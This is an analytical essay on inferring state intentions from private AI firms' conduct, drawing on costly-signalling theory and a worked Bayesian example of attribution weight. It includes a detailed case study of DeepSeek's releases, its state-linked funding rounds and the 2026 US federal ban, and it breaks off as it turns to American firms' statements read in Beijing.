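# Reading state intentions when frontier AI is built by private firms

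## How governments read each other's intentions, and what private AI firms change

Governments judge a rival by its capabilities and its intentions. Capabilities can be observed, for example in satellite photographs of shipyards and in weapons budgets. Intentions are harder to observe because they are the plans of a few leaders, who may disagree with one another, may change their minds and often have good reason to hide what they want. Since the 1960s, scholars of international relations have studied how governments judge each other's intentions and how a sincere government can convince others that it means what it says. Much of that work grew out of the Cold War, when the actions worth watching were those of governments, such as troop movements, missile deployments and arms spending.

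Advanced artificial intelligence does not fit that picture well because private companies build the frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time. When officials in Washington or Beijing try to work out what the other government wants from AI, most of what they can see is company business, such as product launches, chip sales and essays by chief executives. They then have to decide how far any of it reflects a national plan.

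### Why intentions are hard to read

Rivals and allies can misread a government's caution. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023) gives two examples from crisis diplomacy. A government that evacuates its civilians as a dispute escalates may only be prudent, while its rival sees a step toward war. A government that holds back its mobile weapons may hope to ease tensions, but an ally that relies on those weapons may conclude that it is on its own.

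Deception also makes intentions hard to read. Kai Quek (2020) explains in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* that a person cannot prove her private intentions when others know she has an incentive to bluff. A government that plans to exploit its neighbour and one that wants to be left alone both gain from looking peaceful, so an observer cannot use peaceful words to tell them apart.

AI is a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military applications. Chun Hey Brian Kot (2025) argues in an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, that this ambiguity feeds the rivalry between the two countries. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The text of the rule was public, but observers disagreed about its purpose. American officials described a military purpose, and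 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that Washington was not seeking to decouple from China. One analyst whom Kot quotes saw a plan to "openly block China's path to become an advanced economic peer".

Governments can do serious harm by either underestimating or overestimating a rival's hostility. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), remarks that the twentieth century might have looked very different if British leaders had understood the scope of Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. Overestimating hostility feeds the security dilemma, in which one state arms for its own safety, its neighbour feels less safe and arms in turn, and two governments that wanted only security end up in a race. Kot warns that competitive pressure over AI might push states to field untested weapons and could derail talks on reducing the risks.

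Robert Jervis, the Columbia University political scientist who did the most to establish this field, thought needless suspicion was more common than misplaced trust. He counted more cases of statesmen who wrongly believed that others were planning major acts against them than of statesmen whom an aggressor had falsely reassured. But he did not think leaders should always correct for this bias, because a leader who expects misplaced trust to do far more harm than a needless arms race may sensibly lean toward suspicion.

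### Signals, indices and costs

Jervis also supplied much of the vocabulary by separating signals from indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or act meant to tell others what the sender intends, such as a warning, a treaty offer or a speech. An index is evidence of intent that observers think the sender cannot easily manipulate. In *Robert Jervis* (2000), Jack Snyder describes signals as easy to produce and indices as too demanding, or too much a part of the actor's basic make-up, to fake.

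Snyder notes that scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals. Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker could make just as easily whatever their intentions. A costly signal is one that a sender with other intentions would find too damaging to send or to go back on. These terms do not quite replace the older ones, because an index need not be a message. What counts as an index depends on the observer's theory as well as on the evidence. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest. Some leaders believe that governments start foreign quarrels to distract an unhappy public, so they treat riots in a rival's cities as an index of coming aggression, one the rival is unlikely to stage. A colleague who rejects that theory learns nothing about the rival's intentions from the riots.

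Cost matters because sincere and insincere actors alike can take an action that costs nothing. James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways in which leaders can incur costs. They can tie their hands by creating audience costs, which a domestic public imposes on leaders who fail to follow through. Or they can sink costs at the outset, as when they mobilise troops.

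Those two devices suit a government that wants to look resolute. Reassurance instead means convincing a rival that the government does not seek to threaten it. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) models this problem as a game between players who do not know whether they can trust each other. A reassuring gesture, such as pulling troops back, exposes the sender to exploitation. Kydd's central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A gesture can then be risky enough to deter a government that is only pretending, but still worth making for a sincere one. Kydd applies the model to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe were more convincing than his words alone.

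Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that reassurance works between real rivals. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Laboratory players do not risk losing a country, so the experiment is better evidence about the logic of reassurance than about how often governments will dare to try it.

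### The four kinds of costly signal

Quek classified costly signals by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on the sender following through. This gives four types, of which scholars had named only Fearon's two. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, applies all four to AI.

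| Kind | When the sender pays | Plain example | An AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if the sender breaks its word | A president vows on television to defend an ally, knowing that voters would punish a retreat | A public commitment to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever happens next | A state builds a nuclear base on the ally's soil | Large investments in testing facilities |
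| Installment costs | Later, whatever happens next | The same state pays year after year to guard and staff the base | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once, with an offset if the sender follows through | Someone who threatens to move out has already packed the bags | Investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect |

Quek illustrates the last kind with packed bags. Packing is wasted effort if a person stays, but if they leave, it is a chore already done. Having packed therefore makes leaving easier and the threat to leave more believable.

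CSET defines a costly signal as one whose sender would lose something by backing down. This definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs poorly, because a sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down. Here, the term means a signal that would not be worth sending for a sender that was faking its intentions, which is true of all four kinds.

Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Respondents were told that one country was threatening another with war over a piece of territory, and they rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. The signal behind the threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ran to 10. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, only a high cost made the threat more credible than no cost did. Reducible costs made it more credible even when they were low. The respondents were members of the public judging unnamed countries,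 and the signals were threats, so the result may not carry over to a promise of restraint. In an earlier game experiment by Quek, receivers were as likely to give way without a sunk-cost signal as with one.

The Cuban missile crisis offers some support for the reducible kind. In October 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. The order did little for America's military position, but the report was among the most important intelligence to reach Khrushchev shortly before his letter of 26 October, in which he proposed a settlement.

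### The habit of seeing one plan

Reading a government's actions as signals assumes that someone is sending them. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argued that leaders commonly see the behaviour of others as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. He attributed this mostly to what officials can observe. They see the quarrels, botched instructions and late compromises inside their own government, but only the resulting policy of the other. They then look for the rational plan behind that policy, although they know that no such plan would explain their own. Jervis noted the same habit in the US House of Representatives, where Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

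In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were both trying to settle a quarrel over Samoa, but their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each capital assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each became more suspicious of the other. In 1918, the Allied governments overestimated Japan's readiness to act in Siberia without American consent, partly because their ambassadors had talked mostly to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority that favoured doing so.

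The general form of this error is the unitary-actor assumption, which treats a country's government, agencies and firms as one agent with one plan. This shorthand can be useful because governments direct many things, and some are heavily involved in private business, but it misleads observers who forget that it is a simplification.

Observers then interpret the evidence according to their prior beliefs. Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to compare three cases: British views of Nazi Germany, and American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan. Intelligence agencies relied on what they were good at counting, chiefly weapons. Political leaders trusted vivid and personal impressions, and sometimes overlooked signals that had required great sacrifice from the sender. Her theory also predicts that hawkish leaders will dismiss even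 a reassuring act that required sacrifice, either as a trick or as a by-product of the adversary's economic interests. The second explanation is always available for a private company's conduct, and it is often correct.

### What private AI firms change

The agents in Samoa were at least officials whose superiors could recall them. A company that trains a frontier model answers to its owners and customers. Within the law, it decides when to release the model and how open to make it, from selling access to publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Its executives also choose what to say in public, such as whether to talk of a race with another country or of the need for care. By contrast, a private contractor may build a missile, but the government orders it, pays for it and decides where to put it, so a rival who sees it deployed learns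 something about the government.

Ordinary business reasons can explain every one of the company's choices. A launch may come early because a competitor is about to launch. Free publication can win users for a firm that has few, and talk of a race can help raise money. A chief executive's essay reaches investors, customers, regulators and foreign governments on the same day. An investor may read it as a growth plan, a regulator as an argument against new rules, and a foreign ministry as a national strategy that the writer perhaps never had in mind. CSET argues more generally that not all signals are intentional and that companies may weigh costs differently from governments.

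Private AI development also shifts the cost of signals from governments to companies. A costly signal is informative because the sender bears its cost. When a company spends its own money on safety testing, a rival government learns about the company but little about what the company's government would give up, unless that government compelled or financed the spending. Public promises have the same weakness, because an executive who breaks one may lose customers or staff, but the head of government loses nothing.

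Company conduct is most useful as evidence of a government's intent when the government can influence a firm without dictating to it. To serve as an index, the conduct has to be both connected to that intent and hard to stage. A government with full control over a firm can stage the firm's behaviour, while the behaviour of a firm beyond its control may have nothing to do with the government.

Firms can also strengthen a government's message. According to CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, coupling public and private messages and actions "can be a powerful source of costly signaling". The full brief adds the caveat that simultaneous signals may contradict one another, and that officials may misinterpret them without context.

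Attribution weight is the probability that an observer gives to a firm's act reflecting its government's intent. A weight of 1 is the unitary-actor assumption, and a weight of 0 treats the act as purely commercial. According to Kot, the weight should vary by country, depending on how far private interests are subordinate to state objectives and how closely the civilian and military industrial bases are connected. An observer has grounds for a higher weight under what scholars call party-state capitalism, in which the ruling party steers private as well as state-owned firms. In Kot's account, Washington moved from targeted export decisions to country-wide restrictions partly because it found it increasingly hard to tell civilian from military users in China. Kot bases this on a single case and warns that the contrast between a liberal American market and Chinese state capitalism may be a false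 dichotomy.

### An illustrative calculation

A small example shows how much depends on the attribution weight. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. An observer wants to know whether a rival government favours restraint in AI, and begins undecided, with a belief of 0.50 that it does. The rival then makes an official pledge of restraint. A restrained government would make such a pledge with probability 0.8, and an unrestrained one, which also likes to look responsible, with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives

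(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.57.

The pledge changes the belief only a little because it is close to cheap talk. If both kinds of government had been equally likely to make it, the belief would have stayed at 0.50.

Next the rival's leading AI firm announces that it is in a race to build the most powerful system. Suppose first that the observer takes the announcement as the government's own voice, and thinks it would come with probability 0.3 from a restrained government and 0.6 from an unrestrained one. The belief becomes

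(0.57 × 0.3) / (0.57 × 0.3 + 0.43 × 0.6) = 0.40.

The observer now thinks the rival less likely to favour restraint than before the pledge.

Suppose instead that the observer gives the announcement an attribution weight of 0.2. With probability 0.8 the firm is acting for commercial reasons, and a firm with such reasons announces a race half the time under either kind of government. The chance of seeing the announcement is then

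0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46 under a restrained government, and

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52 under an unrestrained one.

The two figures are so close that the announcement hardly helps to tell the governments apart, and the belief falls from 0.57 to 0.54. The firm's announcement would cancel the effect of the pledge only if the weight exceeded about 0.45.

The same discount applies to reassuring acts by the firm, such as delaying a release for safety reasons. Reversing the earlier figures gives such an act a probability of 0.6 if it reflects a restrained government and 0.3 if it reflects an unrestrained one.

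| Attribution weight | Belief after the firm announces a race | Belief after the firm shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

At a weight of 0.2, the firm's restraint raises the belief by three points, compared with sixteen under full attribution. An observer who dismisses a firm's boasts as marketing has to dismiss its caution too, so a government whose companies behave carefully gets almost no credit for it abroad.

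Observers may not weight acts this consistently. An observer who interprets signals as Yarhi-Milo's hawks do might give the announcement of a race full weight and the delayed release a weight of 0.2. After both acts, this observer's belief would be 0.43. A colleague who saw the same two events but gave each a weight of 0.2 would be back at 0.57.

The commercial base rate is as questionable as the weight. The example sets it at 0.5 under both kinds of government, but governments shape markets, and an unrestrained one may write looser rules and hand out more subsidies. If a commercially minded firm announces a race with probability 0.45 under a restrained government and 0.55 under an unrestrained one, the belief falls to 0.50 even at a weight of 0.2, which cancels the effect of the pledge. The announcement is informative even though no official ordered it, because firms are more likely to announce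 a race when the government makes it easier for them to do so.

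## DeepSeek's releases, read as Chinese national strategy

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a model that performed about as well as one of OpenAI's best and that anyone could download and run. Within days investors had sold American technology shares heavily, and people in Washington were arguing about what the release revealed about the Chinese government's plans. At that point the company had no outside investors. By the end of 2026 state-owned companies had put billions of yuan into it, the US government had ordered its products off the systems of civilian agencies, and China's commerce ministry was defending it by appealing to an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. Observers can now check their early guesses about DeepSeek and the Chinese state against nearly two years of events.

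### A hedge fund builds a laboratory

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2015 and that traded using machine learning. According to Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, an essay from a Stanford University research programme, Liang began accumulating thousands of Nvidia chips as early as 2021, before the United States restricted their sale to China. High-Flyer announced in 2023 that it was building large language models, and that July Liang set up DeepSeek with funding from High-Flyer.

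Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips the company had. Mok gives 10,000 A100s, a chip from 2020, and 50,000 H800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy the first American export rules. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors on 26 January 2025, where the estimate was 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s. A participant dismissed talk of 50,000 chips as "definitely not reality".

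The number of chips DeepSeek had bears on whether it received state help. Mok puts the cost of the 10,000 A100s at close to $80 million, which a successful hedge fund could afford. To get many more, DeepSeek would have needed a richer backer, or sellers willing to break the export rules and officials willing to ignore the violations.

The disputed cost of training also raises the question of a hidden sponsor. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, the December 2024 model that preceded R1, took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excluded the price of the chips and, as the company stated, earlier research and experiments. Unnamed experts told Reuters that the earlier stages could have cost more than $1 billion. If they were right, a hidden sponsor is easier to imagine, although Liang later proved rich enough to put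 about $3 billion into the company himself.

In July 2024, when few people abroad had heard of him, Liang explained his motives to the Chinese technology site 36Kr. He said that Chinese companies had enough capital but lacked confidence and the ability to organise talented people for real innovation. His goal was artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and understand as people do. He argued that a closed model protects its owner only temporarily, a laboratory loses little by publishing, and engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Schneider and colleagues noticed that his tone had become more national since his first interview in May 2023. He now wanted to prove to other Chinese engineers that a domestic team could do "hardcore innovation".

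Liang could have said the same things in his interview without meaning them, but he was speaking in Chinese, mostly to engineers he might hire, and had little reason to shape his words for Washington. His company's conduct also matched what he said. It gave its models away, hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese universities, and let them choose much of their own work. Its V2 model, released in 2024, set off a price war that drew in ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A planner who wanted a united national effort would have been unlikely to start by cutting the margins of China's largest technology companies.

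Liang told 36Kr that Chinese AI could not follow others forever and that the country needed people at the technological frontier. Officials in Beijing say much the same, but an entrepreneur can share a government's ambition without taking its instructions, so Liang's patriotism does not settle whether DeepSeek's releases were part of a national strategy.

On the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The premier holds such meetings each winter to collect opinions on his annual report to the legislature from entrepreneurs, academics and people in the arts and sport, and Liang was one of several guests. The organisers must have invited him before R1 came out, and the meeting took place a week before the sell-off of 27 January, when Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value. Someone in the government had therefore noticed DeepSeek because of its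 earlier models. The invitation is good evidence of official interest, but it doesn't show who decided to build or publish R1.

### What observers concluded in 2025

A four-step scale helps compare the readings of R1 that followed. A firm's act is state-directed if officials ordered it. It is state-enabled if they supplied money, protection or other means without choosing the act, and state-tolerated if they knew of it and could have stopped it but didn't. It is commercial if the firm would have done the same whatever the government wanted.

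Mok saw DeepSeek as a mostly commercial success. He compared it with Huawei, the telecoms and chip company whose semiconductor work many observers think the state backs, and judged it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise in a similar way. The ownership record supports him. So does the closed meeting that Schneider and colleagues translated, where participants described quantitative trading as DeepSeek's business model and did not mention state money. But the participants were admirers and investors, and some may have hoped to buy into the company. The absence of a state shareholder also does not rule out other kinds of help, such as cheap land, tax relief or a private request to a supplier.

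The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave the state a larger part. CNAS's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) attributes the breakthrough to the political and financial ecosystem that Beijing had built for AI over a decade, which on the scale above makes R1 state-enabled. The commentary offers four pieces of evidence:

- Beijing's 2021 crackdown on speculative investment forced High-Flyer to look for a business closer to the government's priorities.
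- In December 2023 the authorities of Zhejiang province named DeepSeek a national high-tech enterprise, a status that brings tax relief, subsidies and research grants.
- An investigation by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, had found close ties between DeepSeek and the Communist Party.
- Premier Li had asked Liang for his opinions and suggestions.

The firm does have high-tech status, but Chinese authorities had given it to more than 400,000 firms, so it can hardly explain why this one succeeded. The crackdown may well have pushed Liang towards AI, but that does not mean regulators chose AI for him, and he was already buying chips in 2021. CNAS also places the premier's meeting in early 2024, which would mean the government singled out DeepSeek a year before R1. But the meeting took place on the day R1 was released, which makes it much weaker evidence that official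 favour helped to produce the model.

CNAS's general claim is better supported. China trains many engineers, and its government has made AI a priority for years. DeepSeek drew on both, as American laboratories draw on federal research grants and public universities. But the claim does not help an observer decide what Beijing intended by R1, because it would hold equally for any model from any Chinese laboratory.

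The most hostile reading came from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked* described the company as a tool of the Party for spying, stealing and evading export controls. The committee argued that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through systems connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. It also argued that the chatbot's answers followed the Party's line, that DeepSeek had very probably built its model by training it on the outputs of American models (distillation), and that the company appeared to use tens of thousands of restricted Nvidia chips.

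Some of this was well supported. DeepSeek's own privacy policy told users that it stored their data in China, and testers easily found questions that the chatbot would not answer. But Chinese law requires every public chatbot in the country to uphold "core socialist values", so the censorship shows little about DeepSeek's relation to the Party beyond its obedience to the law. The link to China Mobile was less certain. Security researchers found code on the login page that connected DeepSeek to the operator, but they saw no data pass to it in their North American tests. They could not rule out transfers for other users. Most importantly, the committee's evidence concerned what the Chinese state might gain from DeepSeek and did not establish that the state had commissioned the models.

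In June 2025 a senior State Department official made a more direct accusation, telling Reuters anonymously that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official cited more than 150 references to the company in procurement records of the Chinese military and defence industry, a count Reuters could not independently verify. Even if the count is accurate, it is hard to infer willing support from it, because anyone, including a military institute, can download an open-weight model without asking the company. The official also said that DeepSeek had gone beyond giving access to its published models and had provided technical services to military research institutes. Such services would be strong evidence of willing support, but the government published nothing to back up the claim.

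American officials differed in their responses to DeepSeek in these months. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry and also "very much a positive development", because it promised the same results for less money. Reading the House committee's report as American policy would have been the same mistake as reading R1 as Chinese policy.

### Praise, passports and Huawei chips

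Chinese officials and state media quickly embraced DeepSeek once it was famous. Schneider and colleagues quote *China Daily*, a state newspaper, calling it a "historical moment" when a Chinese model overtook ChatGPT in the United States, where DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's download chart. The founder of a Chinese games studio called DeepSeek an achievement that shapes the national destiny. In February 2025 Xi Jinping received Liang and other entrepreneurs in Beijing.

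Restrictions followed the praise. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology publication, reported that some DeepSeek staff could no longer travel abroad freely and had handed in their passports. The Wall Street Journal had reported shortly before that the authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources. A company may have its own reasons to keep its engineers away from foreign recruiters, but if the reports are right, officials had begun to treat the people who build these models as a resource the country could lose. Such limits are better evidence of state intentions than the newspaper headlines, because they hurt morale and hiring and nobody imposes them to impress foreigners.

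The hardware also changed with V4, which DeepSeek released in preview on 24 April 2026 under open terms. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that the model runs on Huawei chips. Over the preceding year, DeepSeek had helped Huawei and other Chinese chip companies make their products better at running large models. An Austrian report, trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung*, adds that DeepSeek was also writing a programming environment for Huawei's AI processors.

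This work serves Beijing's aim of technological self-sufficiency, but the export controls explain it as well as an order from Beijing would. A laboratory that cannot be sure of its next shipment of American chips needs an alternative, and Liang had told investors and interviewers for years that computing power was his main constraint. The V4 release also does not show that DeepSeek had given up Nvidia, because running a finished model on Huawei chips is easier than training one on them. Later that year, the company doubled the target of its second fundraising round, partly because prices for Nvidia's best chips were rising, so it evidently still expected to buy or rent them.

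V4 also showed that DeepSeek had lost some of its lead. Outside evaluations placed it behind the best American models and some Chinese ones, and its release did not cause a second fall in technology shares. ByteDance, Alibaba and younger firms such as Moonshot AI had more money, and some of DeepSeek's researchers had left for competitors. The industry had turned to agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and need far more computing power than chatbots. Liang, who had refused outside money for years, now needed it.

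### The national fund buys in

On 6 May 2026 the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China's 'Big Fund' leads investment talks* reported that the state's main semiconductor investment fund wanted to lead DeepSeek's first funding round, citing four people with knowledge of the discussions. A later Reuters report, carried in The Standard's *DeepSeek could be valued at up to US$50 billion in first fundraising*, cited a source who instead named the national artificial intelligence fund. The government set up that 60-billion-yuan fund in January 2025, and the semiconductor fund is its main source of money. The two reports probably described one approach by two connected funds.

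In *DeepSeek nears first fundraising round as Chinese state capital joins AI race*, written for a Chinese state news service at the end of May, Zhang (2026) still expected the semiconductor fund to lead the round. But he also quoted an investor who said state capital had been due to dominate the round until DeepSeek opened it to private investors in early May. If the story had ended there, it would have strongly supported those who called DeepSeek a national champion in 2025.

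The round closed in June on different terms. According to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal report, the state AI fund invested about $150 million, far less than it had planned to when it hoped to lead the round. Liang invested about twenty times as much. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that he manages, where they have no votes and must leave the money for five years. Only the state fund bought its stake directly and received voting rights.

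Those votes give the fund little power by themselves, since a billion yuan buys only about 0.3 per cent of a company worth some 350 billion. Small state holdings in Chinese technology firms can carry more power than their size suggests. In 2021, for example, a state-linked investor took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and appointed one of its directors. Accounts of the DeepSeek deal mention the fund's votes but do not mention a board seat.

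DeepSeek never announced the funding round, and private companies have no routine duty to disclose one. One of the first public documents on the price was a stock exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker that had to disclose its tiny indirect stake in DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* calculated the company's value from that filing. To judge how far the state backs a firm like this, outsiders rely heavily on leaks, supplemented by registry entries and filings that the parties cannot easily distort.

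A second round began in July, with a much larger role for state investors. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported the details, and 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed them in Chinese.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value of the company | About 350 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
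| Share of the money from state investors | 2% | 27% |
| National AI fund | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |
| Tencent | 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL (batteries) and its chairman | 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The national AI fund, the investor with the clearest policy mandate, did not increase its contribution. The increase came from wholly or partly state-owned companies with commercial businesses: China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life, and the financial firms CICC and CITIC Securities. Each invested between 2 and 8 billion yuan. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, a report on the company registry for the Shanghai business outlet Yicai, points out that telecoms operators can bring DeepSeek cloud services and corporate customers. China Mobile could therefore have had a commercial reason to invest even without a government request. In 2025 the House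 committee relied on a disputed link in some login code to connect DeepSeek with China Mobile. In late 2026 the registry showed that the operator had an indirect stake of about 1.3 per cent.

State investors supplied 27 per cent of the money in a round that sold about 17 per cent of DeepSeek, so together they acquired a little under 5 per cent of the company. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, they have no votes because the second round used the same kind of partnership as the first. Liang controls that partnership through a firm in which he owns 99 per cent. According to a Chinese-language newspaper report, 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, some state investors stayed out because they would not accept the structure, and those who joined had almost no room to negotiate.

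A government that had built DeepSeek, or meant to take it over, would hardly have accepted such terms. But share registers give an incomplete picture of power under party-state capitalism, because officials can influence a Chinese company without owning any of it, through regulation, its staff's passports and its supply of domestic chips. DeepSeek also needs the securities regulator's consent for the Shanghai listing it is preparing. The two rounds moved DeepSeek from commercial or state-tolerated towards state-enabled, but there is still no public evidence of state direction.

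### Homeland Security's order

The US Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 bars civilian federal agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and requires them to remove those they have. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department made it public on 19 October, and formal publication followed the next day. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) sets out its terms. It covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models. It took effect immediately, although agencies had 60 days to request an exception, and the department must review it every year. It excludes national security systems because the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence have their own powers over those. Private citizens and companies may still use DeepSeek.

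The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which a council of agencies recommends which suppliers to exclude. The government had published its first order under the Act in September 2025, against the software company Acronis AG.

Homeland Security described DeepSeek as a foreign, privately owned company, without calling it an arm of the Party. The company's servers are in a country whose legal system, according to the department, gives the government "extensive authority" over private infrastructure. Material that federal employees typed into the service could therefore reach Chinese officials. The order is dated about a month after the national AI fund bought a stake in DeepSeek, but the company was still privately owned because the stake was only 0.3 per cent.

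This argument concerns what Chinese officials could do with the data, whether or not they or Liang intend to do it. That is sensible for a department that protects federal data, because wrongly assuming good faith could be harmful and the agencies have other models to choose from. But the same reasoning would apply to every company with servers in China, so nobody can learn from the order what Washington believes about DeepSeek in particular.

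The department's evidence supports only part of the ban. The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026), which draws on the signed text, notes that the ban's scope is wider than the discussion of services hosted by DeepSeek. An American firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending prompts abroad, as the search company Perplexity did with R1 in early 2025. For such cases the department warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. This concern has some basis, since the security company Ironscales cautioned in 2025 that users could not rule out hidden data transfers from a local copy without a thorough audit. But the research the department cited concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, so it does not show whether a local copy is dangerous.

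Beijing replied on 20 October. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to stretching the concept of national security and promised to protect the lawful rights of Chinese companies. The commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the measure and accused it of disregarding the consensus between Xi and Trump (The Korea Times, *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, 2026). It also urged Washington to use the AI dialogue that the two governments had agreed to in September. On the same day, it protested against American sanctions on five other Chinese entities over alleged theft of AI trade secrets.

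The dates complicate the ministry's complaint. The order predates the September summit by two months, so it cannot have been intended as a retreat from what the presidents agreed there. But it was published after the summit, on the same day the State Department announced the trade-secret sanctions. An official in Beijing could reasonably suspect coordination. Slow federal procedure could also explain the delay, and the public record does not show which it was.

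Beijing's defence of DeepSeek is also weak evidence of state direction, because governments commonly protest when a foreign state shuts out one of their companies, including companies they have no hand in running. China's own proposals to restrict exports of certain advanced AI models may matter more for attribution. Beijing put them forward a week before the order became public, according to CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*. If the final rules cover the publication of open weights, any later DeepSeek release will have at least the government's permission, which nobody has shown that R1 had.

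### Wrong, early or self-fulfilling

On the available evidence, the January 2025 reading of R1 as national strategy was wrong about how the model came to exist. The money came from a hedge fund, and the founder had bought his chips before most people were thinking about chatbots. The main evidence offered for a state plan either applied to hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms or dated from the day of the release. New evidence could change this conclusion. The most serious unresolved claim is the State Department official's, about services to military institutes, although it concerns what DeepSeek did with its models rather than why it built them.

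The reading did better as a forecast. Seventeen months after R1, a state fund became a shareholder, and four months later state investors supplied over a quarter of a very large funding round. Those who predicted that Beijing would not leave such a company alone were right. They were less accurate about the form its involvement would take, since they expected a national champion under Party control, and DeepSeek's founder has so far taken the state's money while keeping voting control.

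It is harder to establish whether foreign suspicion helped bring this about. Plausibly, if Americans restrict a private firm because they see it as an instrument of the state, the firm loses foreign suppliers and customers and turns to the one government that will support it. The export controls worked somewhat like this, because they gave DeepSeek a strong reason to adapt its models to Huawei's chips. But Washington imposed them in 2022, before DeepSeek existed, so they cannot have been a response to anyone's reading of R1. The premier's invitation also came before the foreign alarm. The Homeland Security order cannot explain the state money in the second round, because the department kept the order from the public until the round was almost complete.

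The shock in American markets after R1's release helped turn a little-known laboratory into a source of national pride, and Xi's reception and the reported travel limits came within about two months. In that sense, foreign reaction raised DeepSeek's value to the Chinese state. But DeepSeek needed outside capital because computing costs were rising, and it would probably have needed it even without suspicion in Washington. The foreign reaction was therefore only partly self-fulfilling, explaining some of the official embrace but little of the investment.

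The sequence of releases is a reason to set the attribution weight separately for each one. R1 deserves a low weight. V4 deserves a higher one because it appeared after a year of official attention and ran on chips that Beijing wants to promote. A model that DeepSeek published after a Shanghai listing and under Chinese export rules would deserve a higher weight still. The higher weights for later releases would not justify raising R1's.

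## American AI companies' statements about China, read in Beijing

While Americans argued over whether DeepSeek acted for the Chinese state, officials, journalists and scholars in China were studying what American AI companies wrote about China. These companies publish policy papers, testify to Congress and explain at length what they want their government to do. Most of the Chinese comment was about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote much of the material himself.

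### What the companies asked Washington to do

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei (2025) called in the Wall Street Journal for strong export controls. He told the incoming administration that it had a chance to secure a historic advantage for the United States and the free world. His co-author, Matt Pottinger, had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

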